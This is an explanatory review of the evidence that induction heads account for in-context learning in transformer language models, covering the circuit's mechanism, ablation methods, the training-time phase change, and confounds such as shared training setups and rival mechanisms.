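# Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large language models? The evidence and its confounds

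## In-context learning, induction heads and the attribution question

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its prompt to improve its predictions. For example, a model that has processed a page about a family called Dursley predicts the name more confidently the next time it comes up. A model whose prompt contains ten English words with their French translations will often translate an eleventh. The model's weights don't change, so whatever produces the improvement happens while the model processes the prompt.

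An induction head is a small component that completes repeated patterns. If one token followed another earlier in the text, the head makes the second more likely when the first appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might supply most of the in-context learning in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still give the induction head as their first example of a circuit in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that reverse-engineers neural networks, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) calls it the canonical circuit for in-context learning. Neither description establishes how much in-context learning induction heads explain, and Olsson and colleagues themselves called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

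### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "Mrs" is one token, while a rarer one such as "Dursley" splits into several ("D", "urs" and "ley"). At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3.0. When the loss drops by one nat, the probability assigned to the correct token has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

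The models at issue are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the simplified form that Barez and colleagues give, which leaves out a rescaling step, one full layer does this:

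new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from them in those proportions and adds it to the current position's stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately and nonlinearly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied models without MLP layers, partly because they had had much less success in understanding those layers, which by their account hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Much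 of the later dispute goes back to this omission, since every large language model has MLP layers.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term for two things that they measure quite differently.

One is the fall in loss along a text. Tokens late in a document are easier to predict than tokens near its start, because the model has more to go on. Olsson and colleagues took this approach from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, and summarised it in a single number. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later named it the token-loss difference:

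token-loss difference = L(50) − L(500)

Here L(n) is the model's average loss at the nth token over many texts. A higher value of the difference means the model benefits more from context. Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so a more negative value of their "in-context learning score" is better. Yin and Steinhardt flipped the sign, and renamed the measure to avoid confusion with the other meaning of "in-context learning".

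Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Its token-loss difference is 0.4 nats, so it typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later point. A better model with losses of 2.2 and 1.8 predicts far more accurately at both points but has the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues found a difference of roughly 0.4 nats in their trained models with more than one layer.

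Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, but the token-loss difference measures only the change between the 50th and 500th tokens. They described the choice of these positions as somewhat arbitrary and reached the same conclusions with others. The 500th token is near the end of the 512-token texts they used, and by the 50th a model has usually had enough text to establish the language and the kind of document.

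The other meaning is few-shot learning, which the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues made famous in 2020. The prompt contains a few worked examples of a task followed by a new question, and the experimenter counts how often the model answers correctly. Yin and Steinhardt used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, with ten solved examples and one query in each prompt. Few-shot accuracy is closer to what most people mean by in-context learning and to what makes it useful, which is that one model can do many tasks without retraining.

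Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss measure because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it isolates no particular behaviour, but expected it to correlate with task performance on average. Even so, a model could get much better at repeating names and phrases, which are common in ordinary text, without getting better at inferring a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that the two measures do differ in practice. Few-shot accuracy in their models depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task in the prompt, while the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads in most of the models. Whether induction heads explain in-context learning may therefore depend on whether it is measured by token loss or by few-shot accuracy.

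### How the induction circuit works

Elhage and colleagues analyzed a two-layer model without MLP layers and found that a pair of heads, one in each layer, performed induction. One of their test texts was the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Suppose "Mrs" is at position 20, the "D" of "Dursley" is at position 21, and "Mrs" appears again at position 90. The model then has to predict the token at position 91.

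1. **The previous-token head.** In the first layer, one head attends at every position mainly to the position just before it, and adds a record of that earlier token to the stream. The stream at position 21 now carries two pieces of information: the token here is "D", and the token before it was "Mrs".
2. **The match.** In the second layer, the induction head at position 90 forms a query, a vector that encodes the current token, "Mrs". It compares the query with a key from each earlier position. The head's weights take the key from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 21 encodes "Mrs" and not "D". Query and key agree, and position 21 receives most of the attention.
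3. **The copy.** What the head then moves from position 21 is the identity of the token that stands there. Its output raises the logit of "D", and the model predicts "D".

After "D", the same steps favour "urs" and then "ley", so the circuit can reproduce a whole name or sentence from its first token. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, but it favours the wrong token whenever a pattern breaks. For example, the first "Mrs Potter" in that paragraph comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley", so induction favours "Dursley" there.

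Everything hangs on the key having moved along by one token, and this is why the circuit needs two layers. A head's attention from position i to position j grows with the score

q(i) · k(j) / √d

where q(i) is the query at i, k(j) is the key at j and d is the length of these vectors. For induction, k(j) has to depend on the token at j − 1. But a head in the first layer has only the original encodings to work with, so it builds k(j) from the token at j alone, plus in some models its position. Nothing at position 21 yet shows that "Mrs" came before. An earlier head must first put that information there for a later head to use, which Elhage and colleagues call composition.

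Elhage and colleagues found a cruder mechanism in one-layer models, whose heads learn fixed associations among three tokens, such as "keep", "in" and "mind" with a gap after the first. This causes odd errors, because a head that favours both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also favour "keep in bay". One-layer models do copy earlier tokens, but only into places where general statistics make the token plausible, whereas the two-layer circuit uses what followed the token last time. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot perform induction unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can. The proof counts the information that one part of the computation would have to pass to another. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that a one-layer transformer fails if its size grows more slowly than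 the length of the text.

A two-layer induction circuit can work in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 of a circuit that uses positions: an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and fetches their positions, and the induction head then attends to the token after each copy. Some induction heads match several preceding tokens instead of one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* proves that the two-layer circuit can also blend evidence from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did, and that strict matching is the special case in which the attention weights are very large.

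### The prefix-matching score

Tracing the circuit through the weights is feasible in a two-layer model but much harder in a large one with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

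The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. Yin and Steinhardt's version is the easiest to write down. Draw 50 random tokens, r(1) to r(50), and repeat them in the same order as r′(1) to r′(50). For a given head, let a(x → y) be the share of attention that it pays to y when the current token is x. Then

prefix-matching score = (1/50) × the sum, for i from 1 to 50, of a(r′(i) → r(i+1))

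with r(51) standing for the first token of the second copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 1,000 such sequences, while Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten.

The random tokens remove an obvious confound, which is another possible cause of the same result. In ordinary English, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" because surnames follow titles. Random text has no such pattern, so only repetition can determine where the head attends.

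*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.011. Scores fall along a continuum, however, so any line between induction heads and other heads is partly a convention (Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2 percent in each model). The score also does not measure copying. In their models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend exactly where induction predicts but lower the logit of the token they attend to. And because the score is measured on random tokens, it does not show what else the same head does with real text.

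### Existence, contribution and majority

The 2022 proposal combines three claims: induction heads exist in large models, they contribute to in-context learning, and they account for most of it.

There is little doubt that induction heads exist in large language models. Olsson and colleagues found heads that meet their definition in models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported applying the same test to publicly available models and finding likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

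Showing that induction heads contribute to in-context learning requires evidence linking the heads to the model's performance. Correlational evidence shows only that the two vary together. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads appear in training at about the same time as the token-loss difference jumps, but the heads could cause the jump or some third development could cause both. A correlation across fully trained models has the same weakness and may also be hard to detect. Among the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, those with higher top induction scores tended to gain more from context, but with so few models the trend was not statistically significant.

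Causal evidence comes from changing one thing and measuring what happens to the other. The standard tool is ablation. The experimenter runs the model as usual and records its performance, then runs it again with one component's output replaced, and takes the difference:

effect of a component = performance of the intact model − performance with the component's output replaced

The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. Olsson and colleagues used zero. Yin and Steinhardt used the average, because a zero can put the rest of the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the damage is then little evidence of what the component normally does. Either way, if performance falls more than it does after removing random heads, the component was contributing something.

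The mechanism itself also suggests that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. A head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and promotes whatever followed them is bound to help wherever text repeats, and it has more to draw on as the text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues considered this strong support for some contribution in models of any size, but it doesn't show how large that contribution is.

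The majority claim is the hardest to establish because it requires knowing the total, the share due to induction heads, and whether the shares add up, which in a network they often do not. For example, a model might have a token-loss difference of 0.4 nats and two mechanisms, either of which could produce all of it alone. Removing one leaves the difference unchanged and removing both eliminates it, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ablation can also overstate the shares. The induction circuit requires both the previous-token head and the induction head, so removing either one disables it, and a researcher who credits each with the whole effect gets shares that total 200 percent.

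*Reading Without a Reader* illustrates the difficulty. In Pythia-70M, ablating the strongest induction head lowered a score for completing copied text by 1.41, and ablating the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. Both components matter to the model's copying, but the two figures are not shares of a single total. The paper claims only that induction circuits have a causal role, without ranking them above the MLP layers. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. They attribute much of the difficulty of showing that a circuit is both necessary and sufficient to redundant pathways.

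Whether induction heads account for most in-context learning also depends on how both terms are defined. Someone who counts only literal copying as induction will credit these heads with less than someone who includes looser matching, such as pairing a word with its translation. Olsson and colleagues used the looser definition for large models. The measure of in-context learning matters too, because heads that account for most of the token-loss difference do not necessarily account for most of few-shot accuracy.

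Olsson and colleagues included a table rating their evidence that induction heads contribute some, or a majority, of in-context learning in three classes of model. For small models (one to six layers) without MLP layers, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, they rated the causal evidence as strong for some contribution and medium for a majority. For large models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters and all included MLP layers, they rated the evidence for both claims as medium. The evidence for some contribution in large models was correlation and the argument from mechanism, while the evidence for a majority was correlation alone.

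The grades closely follow the experiments. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 models, but none in the large models. A bigger model has more heads to remove and each removal takes longer to test, so the computation needed for a full set grows faster than the size of the model. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in the models people use was therefore first made without any ablation evidence from those models, and Olsson and colleagues warned that the correlations supporting it might have another cause.

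## Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training

Olsson and colleagues found these correlations by saving snapshots of 34 transformers during training (copies of each model's weights at intervals) and taking the same measurements on each snapshot. The models ranged from a single layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, and the token-loss difference jumped at about the same time.

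### The phase change

Early in training, a model gains little from a long text. Its token-loss difference is below 0.15 nats, and its loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of the text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference rises to about 0.4 nats, where it stays for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. In the large models, it happens perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. The timing is approximate, and the paper's technical details give a window of about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

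Induction heads form in the same window, when the prefix-matching scores of some heads rise abruptly. The training loss also has a bump there. The loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but here it briefly falls faster, the only time in training that it does. The bump is notable because the training loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing the curve.

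To see how the models' predictions changed overall, the team recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these losses vary most, to plot each model's path through training in two dimensions. The paths turn sharply during the phase change.

Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, their token-loss difference never grows much, and their loss curve has no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of the deeper ones first separate from the one-layer curve at the phase change.

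### From timing to cause

Olsson and colleagues set out the case for a causal reading roughly as follows:

1. Induction heads form at the same time as the token-loss difference jumps, in models of many sizes.
2. Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, so there is almost surely some connection between them.
3. The simplest connection is that induction heads are the main cause of the jump.
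4. More than 75 percent of the final token-loss difference appears in this window, so induction heads are responsible for about that much of it.

The shared timing makes some connection between induction heads and in-context learning hard to dispute. Concluding that the heads cause in-context learning relies on simplicity, since a common cause could equally explain the connection. The team also compared the models' predictions for the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the phase change, and most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where induction favours "Dursley". A general improvement in the use of context would not obviously make any prediction worse. However, the team offered this single paragraph as an illustration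 rather than as systematic evidence.

Olsson and colleagues described the 75 percent figure as what one might "naively" believe. Accepting it means attributing to induction heads all the in-context learning that appeared while they were forming, and none that appeared before or after. It also means assuming that whatever produced the token-loss difference at 5 billion tokens still produces it at the end of training. Olsson and colleagues considered the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training, since much could change in between. The figure is also approximate. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats is 62.5 percent of the final value, and the difference would have to start at 0.1 nats or less for the rise to reach 75 percent.

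A scheduled adjustment to the training settings could also have caused these changes to happen together, but the team found none that seemed to match the timing. The small models went through the transition between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The team lowered weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, which was too late. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, is harder to rule out. In the small models it rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ended during the transition. But the one-layer models went through the same warm-up without a phase change. The warm-up may therefore have influenced when the transition came, but it can't have been enough to produce it.

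### Few snapshots, single runs and shared data

Each small model had 200 snapshots, one roughly every 50 million tokens. Each large model had only 14 or 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. All the large models used about a million tokens per step early on, so the relevant snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of them is between 2.5 and 5 billion. (The two largest models switched to more tokens per step after 2.1 billion, so their later snapshots are even further apart.) Two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous in these snapshots, and it would often be impossible to tell which came first.

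Later work on public models improves on this less than the number of checkpoints suggests. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. They found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the sizes they analyzed, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so few of them fall in the period when induction heads form.

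Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once. A single run can be unusual because its starting weights, and usually the order of its data, are random. *PolyPythias* (2025) made it possible to compare runs by adding 45 to the Pythia family, for a total of ten at each of five sizes, with different random seeds and data orders. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He measured how much each head attends to the previous token, as the first head in the induction circuit does. Strong previous-token attention consistently appeared after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs, based only on the training step, explained 95 percent of the variation in the highest previous-token attention score.

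In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied induction heads themselves, repeating six of their training setups with three seeds each. The heads formed at nearly the same step across seeds, so chance differences between runs are a poor explanation for when they appear. But neither study tracked the token-loss difference across seeds, so the evidence that the two changes coincide still comes mainly from single runs.

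Another possible confound is that Olsson and colleagues' models that shared a dataset were trained on the same texts in the same order. If there was a long stretch of very repetitive computer code around the three-billionth token, for example, every model would have reached it at the same point in training, and it might have triggered both induction heads and some other use of context. The team partly ruled this out by training another set of small models on internet books alone, and the phase change developed in the same way. Trott's result also counts against a trigger at one point in the data, at least for previous-token heads, because the *PolyPythias* runs used different data orders.

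### A shared cause

None of these checks addresses the possibility that something else produces both the induction heads and much of the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggested, for example, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns composition between heads. Induction heads need this composition, and many other mechanisms that use context might need it too. All of them could then appear together, and induction heads would be only one of several contributors to the improvement.

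A made-up example shows why the training curves can't settle this. Suppose a model starts with a token-loss difference of 0.10 nats and ends with 0.40. Two mechanisms, induction and some other form of composition, produce the extra 0.30. Both switch on together, and s stands for how far the switch has gone, from 0 to 1. If induction supplies a share w of the gain, then

token-loss difference = 0.10 + 0.30 × w × s + 0.30 × (1 − w) × s = 0.10 + 0.30 × s

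The share w cancels out. Suppose also that the best head's prefix-matching score rises to 0.9 in step with s. A researcher could measure the values in the first three columns of the table. The other columns give induction's contribution in nats under three different splits.

| Training tokens | Prefix-matching score | Token-loss difference | Induction's part if w = 90% | If w = 50% | If w = 10% |
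|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 billion | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The measured columns are perfectly correlated however the rise is divided between the two mechanisms. A researcher who assumed that induction heads caused the whole rise would credit them with 0.30 nats, even if they supplied only 0.03. More snapshots or models wouldn't help if the two mechanisms always switched on together. If the other mechanism switched on half a billion tokens after the induction heads, the token-loss difference would rise in two steps. The 200 snapshots of a small model could reveal those steps, but the 15 of a large one probably couldn't.

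Separating the two mechanisms requires an intervention that affects only one of them. Removing the induction heads at the end of training would raise the loss by 0.27, 0.15 or 0.03 nats in the three cases, if the contributions are additive. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models and also changed the architecture to make induction heads form earlier.

There is good evidence that other heads form at about the same time as induction heads. Tigges and colleagues followed the heads that Pythia models use for two simple tasks. In one, the prompt describes John and Mary going shopping and John handing over a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. The models rely partly on induction heads for this, but also on name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it, and on copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of likely words that have already appeared.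 Name-mover heads emerged between about 2 and 8 billion tokens into training. Copy-suppression heads emerged on a similar timescale, as did successor heads, which promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

At least two of these types contribute to in-context learning in the broad sense, since the model has to take the name from the prompt. Tigges and colleagues chose heads relevant to particular tasks, so their results don't show how much such heads lower the loss on ordinary text. The results also don't show that learning composition made the heads appear together, but they do give the shared-timing scenario some empirical support.

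In a much simpler system, however, an induction head can form without help from other developing mechanisms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a minimal transformer whose behavior can be described by 19 adjustable quantities. During training, three of them grew large and together formed an induction head, and the loss fell as they grew. When only those three were free to change, the head formed in much the same way and slightly faster. But this model had only one in-context task to learn, and an induction head was enough to solve it. A language model learns from text that rewards many uses of context, which encourages other mechanisms to develop at the same time.

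### The flat score

After the phase change, the token-loss difference stays almost constant. It is also nearly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, which Olsson and colleagues listed as an unexplained curiosity. One would expect larger models to use context better, and models to keep improving with training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested whether the small differences in in-context learning between models resulted from measuring it between the 50th and 500th tokens. The differences were still small when the loss at various positions was compared with the loss at the 8,192nd token, the last in the models' context window. Under some of these definitions, small models did slightly more in-context learning than large ones. Large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. Around the 100th token,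 small models catch up a little, perhaps because they are still picking up easy information that large models have already extracted.

That explains where the large models' advantage lies, but not why the remaining improvement is nearly constant. Olsson and colleagues considered two explanations with different implications for induction heads.

One possible explanation is that two opposing trends cancel out. A model that already predicts well at the 50th token has less left to gain, and further gains are harder, so it may need more sophisticated mechanisms than a weak model does to lower its loss by another 0.4 nats. Induction heads could then account for most of the 0.4 nats in a small model but much less in a large one, or for most of it at 5 billion tokens but much less at the end of training. The team found it mysterious that the two trends should balance so exactly.

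The other explanation is that knowledge and context supply largely separate information. A model can't work out from knowledge of the world what an unknown novelist has called the main character, but once the name has appeared, even a two-layer model can copy it. If most of the token-loss difference comes from information of this kind, the difference would be about the same size for every model able to copy, and induction heads could account for most of it at any scale. The flat score fits both explanations, so it does not show whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

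Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, showed that a model's copying can improve greatly while its token-loss difference stays flat. They trained a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion tokens. In a separate copying test, each prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to supply the next six. Accuracy stayed low until 10 billion tokens and surged at 15 billion. They compare this to grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

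The delay also depended on the number of weight updates rather than the amount of text. Models with half or twice the batch size (the number of sequences processed per update) learned to copy after about the same number of updates, roughly 38,000, despite seeing very different numbers of tokens. In the one model whose heads the team tracked, induction heads developed first in the shallow layers and later in deeper ones.

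The circuits may therefore still be developing even when the token-loss difference is flat. But the surge may make a steady improvement in copying look sudden, because an answer counts only if it reproduces the whole six-token ending. If a model gets each token right 70 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 12 percent of the endings. At 95 percent per token, it completes 74 percent. When Aoyama and colleagues used an easier test, predicting single tokens in a repeated random sequence, accuracy rose only slightly later than the prefix-matching score.

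The test also differs from ordinary text, which seldom requires a model to find one passage among 50 strings of random tokens. The improvement in copying after 10 billion tokens evidently had little effect on the token-loss difference. This is evidence against treating the copying of random tokens as a direct measure of the skill behind that difference, but it doesn't show that a mechanism other than induction had taken over.

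The set of heads that perform induction also changes during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. About two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit were already identifiable within the first 2 percent of training. Yet the induction heads at formation and those at the end overlapped by only about a third, counting shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set. This can happen if many early heads later stop performing induction. For example, if there were 17 heads at first and 9 at the end, with 6 in common, two thirds of the final set would have been present early on, but the overlap would be only 6 out of 20.

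Some of the early heads became attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, and removing these no longer harmed induction. Others began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and removing those still harmed it.

This turnover is limited evidence for a new mechanism. Xu tested the models on artificial repeated patterns, so the results show different heads coming to perform the same function. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the heads involved in the name task changed over training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Showing that in-context learning had passed from induction to another mechanism would require measuring what each type of head contributes to it at several points in training.

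### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues had another reason for extending their conclusion to large models. In ablations of small models without MLP layers, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference. Large models gave similar results on every measurement the team could make at all sizes. They also went through a phase change, with similar token-loss differences before and after it and similar paths on the two-dimensional plot, and their induction heads formed at the same time. The team asked where the explanation could change between two layers and 40, and why no measurement showed the change.

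This argument from continuity is reasonable but limited, and the team rated it as only an analogy. Most of these measurements wouldn't detect a change in induction's share. In the example above, that share could fall from 90 percent in a small model to 10 percent in a large one without changing the prefix-matching score or the token-loss difference.

Olsson and colleagues found one alternative explanation most compelling, which is that other mechanisms form alongside induction heads in larger models. Their two-layer models had 24 attention heads, while the 13-billion-parameter model had 1,600, leaving room for kinds of composition that a small model can't fit. If all the heads that depend on composition form during the phase change, then above some size the others could together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

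Some of the team's other measurements differ with model size. In small models without MLP layers, induction heads form in the last layer, so no later head can use their output. In the 24-layer and 40-layer models, most form in the first half of the network, with many layers after them. Those later layers might only refine what the induction heads supply, or they might perform separate computations on the context. The prefix-matching and copying scores also separate induction heads from other heads less sharply in the large models.

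Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of very different sizes solve the name task with similar algorithms, although the larger models use more components. This supports continuity across model sizes for one task, but it doesn't establish whether the balance between induction and other mechanisms stays the same across all the text a model reads.

### Does agreement across sizes count as independent evidence?

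The coincidence seems more impressive because it recurs in models of such different sizes. How much each additional model adds depends on what determines the timing. Aoyama and colleagues found that the training setup predicts it well. The relevant settings are the batch size B and the context size C, the number of tokens in each training sequence. They recorded the point at which the prefix-matching score began its steep rise in 35 models, and fitted this formula:

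updates before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update processes B × C tokens, so the equivalent in training tokens is

tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens. A formula for the number of tokens needed gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed counts. Adding model size to the formula made no detectable difference (p = 0.966).

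This last result covers models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but every model above 350 million was a Pythia model with the same batch size and context size. The formula has therefore been shown to work with varied settings only in smaller models. A modest effect of model size is also possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval allows nearly a twofold difference in timing in either direction across the full range of sizes. Trott did find that previous-token attention appears somewhat earlier and rises more steeply in larger Pythia models, although his largest had only 410 million parameters.

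The formula also doesn't exactly fit the 2022 models. The small models processed about a million tokens per update. If each training sequence filled their context window of 8,192 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. That context size is four times the largest among the 35 models used to derive the formula, and the long learning-rate warm-up may have slowed the 2022 models down. Evidently, settings other than batch size and context size also matter.

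Even so, the main finding makes the agreement across sizes weaker evidence. Both the small and the large models of 2022 processed about a million tokens per update early in training, with the same context size and similar data. If those settings largely determine when induction heads form, models of every size should form them at about the same time. The shared timing is then closer to one observation about a training setup than to dozens of independent observations.

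Within each model, the token-loss difference jumped when the induction heads formed. An unrelated process would not be expected to follow the same schedule, so the repetition across model sizes still strengthens the case for some connection. It is much weaker evidence that induction heads are the main cause, because the same settings might also determine when rival mechanisms form. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier found that batch size has a similar effect on when attention heads begin to follow the grammatical structure of sentences.

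Models with different training setups would provide a better test. In the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with several seeds, induction heads began to form anywhere from about 20 million to more than 400 million tokens into training. If the token-loss difference jumped when induction heads formed in every run, any rival mechanism would have to respond to batch size and context size in the same way. The published results do not include this comparison. Aoyama and colleagues tracked attention and copying, and they measured the final loss on passages of only 64 tokens, which are too short to contain a 500th token.

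## Changing the architecture to move the transition

If induction heads produce the jump in the token-loss difference, making them easier to form should move the jump too. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering the attention heads. Ordinary one-layer models have neither induction heads nor a phase change, but they also differ from deeper models in many other ways. So the researchers looked for a very small change that would let a single layer perform induction, and compared models with and without it.

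### Smeared keys

In an ordinary model, an earlier head has to supply the information about the previous token that induction needs. Olsson and colleagues built this step into the attention calculation instead, by mixing each key with the key from the previous position:

new k(j) = s × k(j) + (1 − s) × k(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. At s = 1 it is an ordinary attention head. At s = 0 it uses the previous token's key for each position. The first token has no predecessor, so its key is unchanged at any value of s.

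In the Harry Potter example, "Mrs" is at positions 20 and 90 and "D" is at position 21. With s near 0, position 21 has the key of "Mrs", so the query from position 90 matches it. The values have not shifted, so the head copies "D".

Some made-up scores show how this depends on s. Suppose the query for "Mrs" scores 10 against the key of "Mrs" and 0 against every other key. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so over the 90 positions it works out as follows:

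| s | Score at first "Mrs" | Score at "D" | Score at second "Mrs" | Attention to "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 99% |

The ordinary head finds both copies of "Mrs" but not the token that followed the first one.

The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* assumes that each key depends only on its own token and position, which isn't true of smeared keys. The theorem also doesn't rule out induction in ordinary one-layer models of the size used in 2022. It shows that for a one-layer model to solve the task, the number of heads times the vector length times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. Twelve heads and vectors of 768 numbers already give 9,216 before counting precision, more than the 8,192 tokens in the context window. The evidence that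 such models don't learn induction comes from training them.

### Effects on the phase change

Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys and compared each with an ordinary model trained identically. Of the one-layer models, only the smeared one went through the phase change. The two-layer smeared model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. The paper's main text extends the second result to "two-layer and larger models", but according to its technical details, the team presented smeared models only at one and two layers.

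These results are evidence against the idea that, in small models, learning composition between layers causes the jump and induction heads are just one by-product of that learning. A one-layer model has no earlier layer for its heads to compose with, yet it goes through the phase change once its keys include the previous token. Smeared keys also don't make composition easier in general, so if composition were the cause, the jump in the two-layer model should have come at the same point in training as it does without them.

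Olsson and colleagues also considered whether induction heads are one of several major contributors. If so, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time. For example, if the token-loss difference rose from 0.10 to 0.40 nats and induction heads supplied half of the gain, a two-layer smeared model would reach 0.25 first and 0.40 later. They reported instead that the improvement moved together with the induction heads.

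One weakness in this inference is that smearing changes every head, including those that never perform induction. Any head can now look up a position by the token before it, which might help with uses of context other than induction.

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial check with a similar design. It mixed both the keys and the values (the information that a head moves) with those of the previous position, and trained models on random sequences in which induction always gave the right answer. A one-layer model with this change learned the task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. Ordinary one-layer models struggled, and going from two ordinary layers to four didn't speed up learning. The change neither helped nor hurt when the task was to memorize fixed three-token sequences, so its benefit was not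 a general improvement in learning. However, memorizing short sequences is only one of the alternatives to induction.

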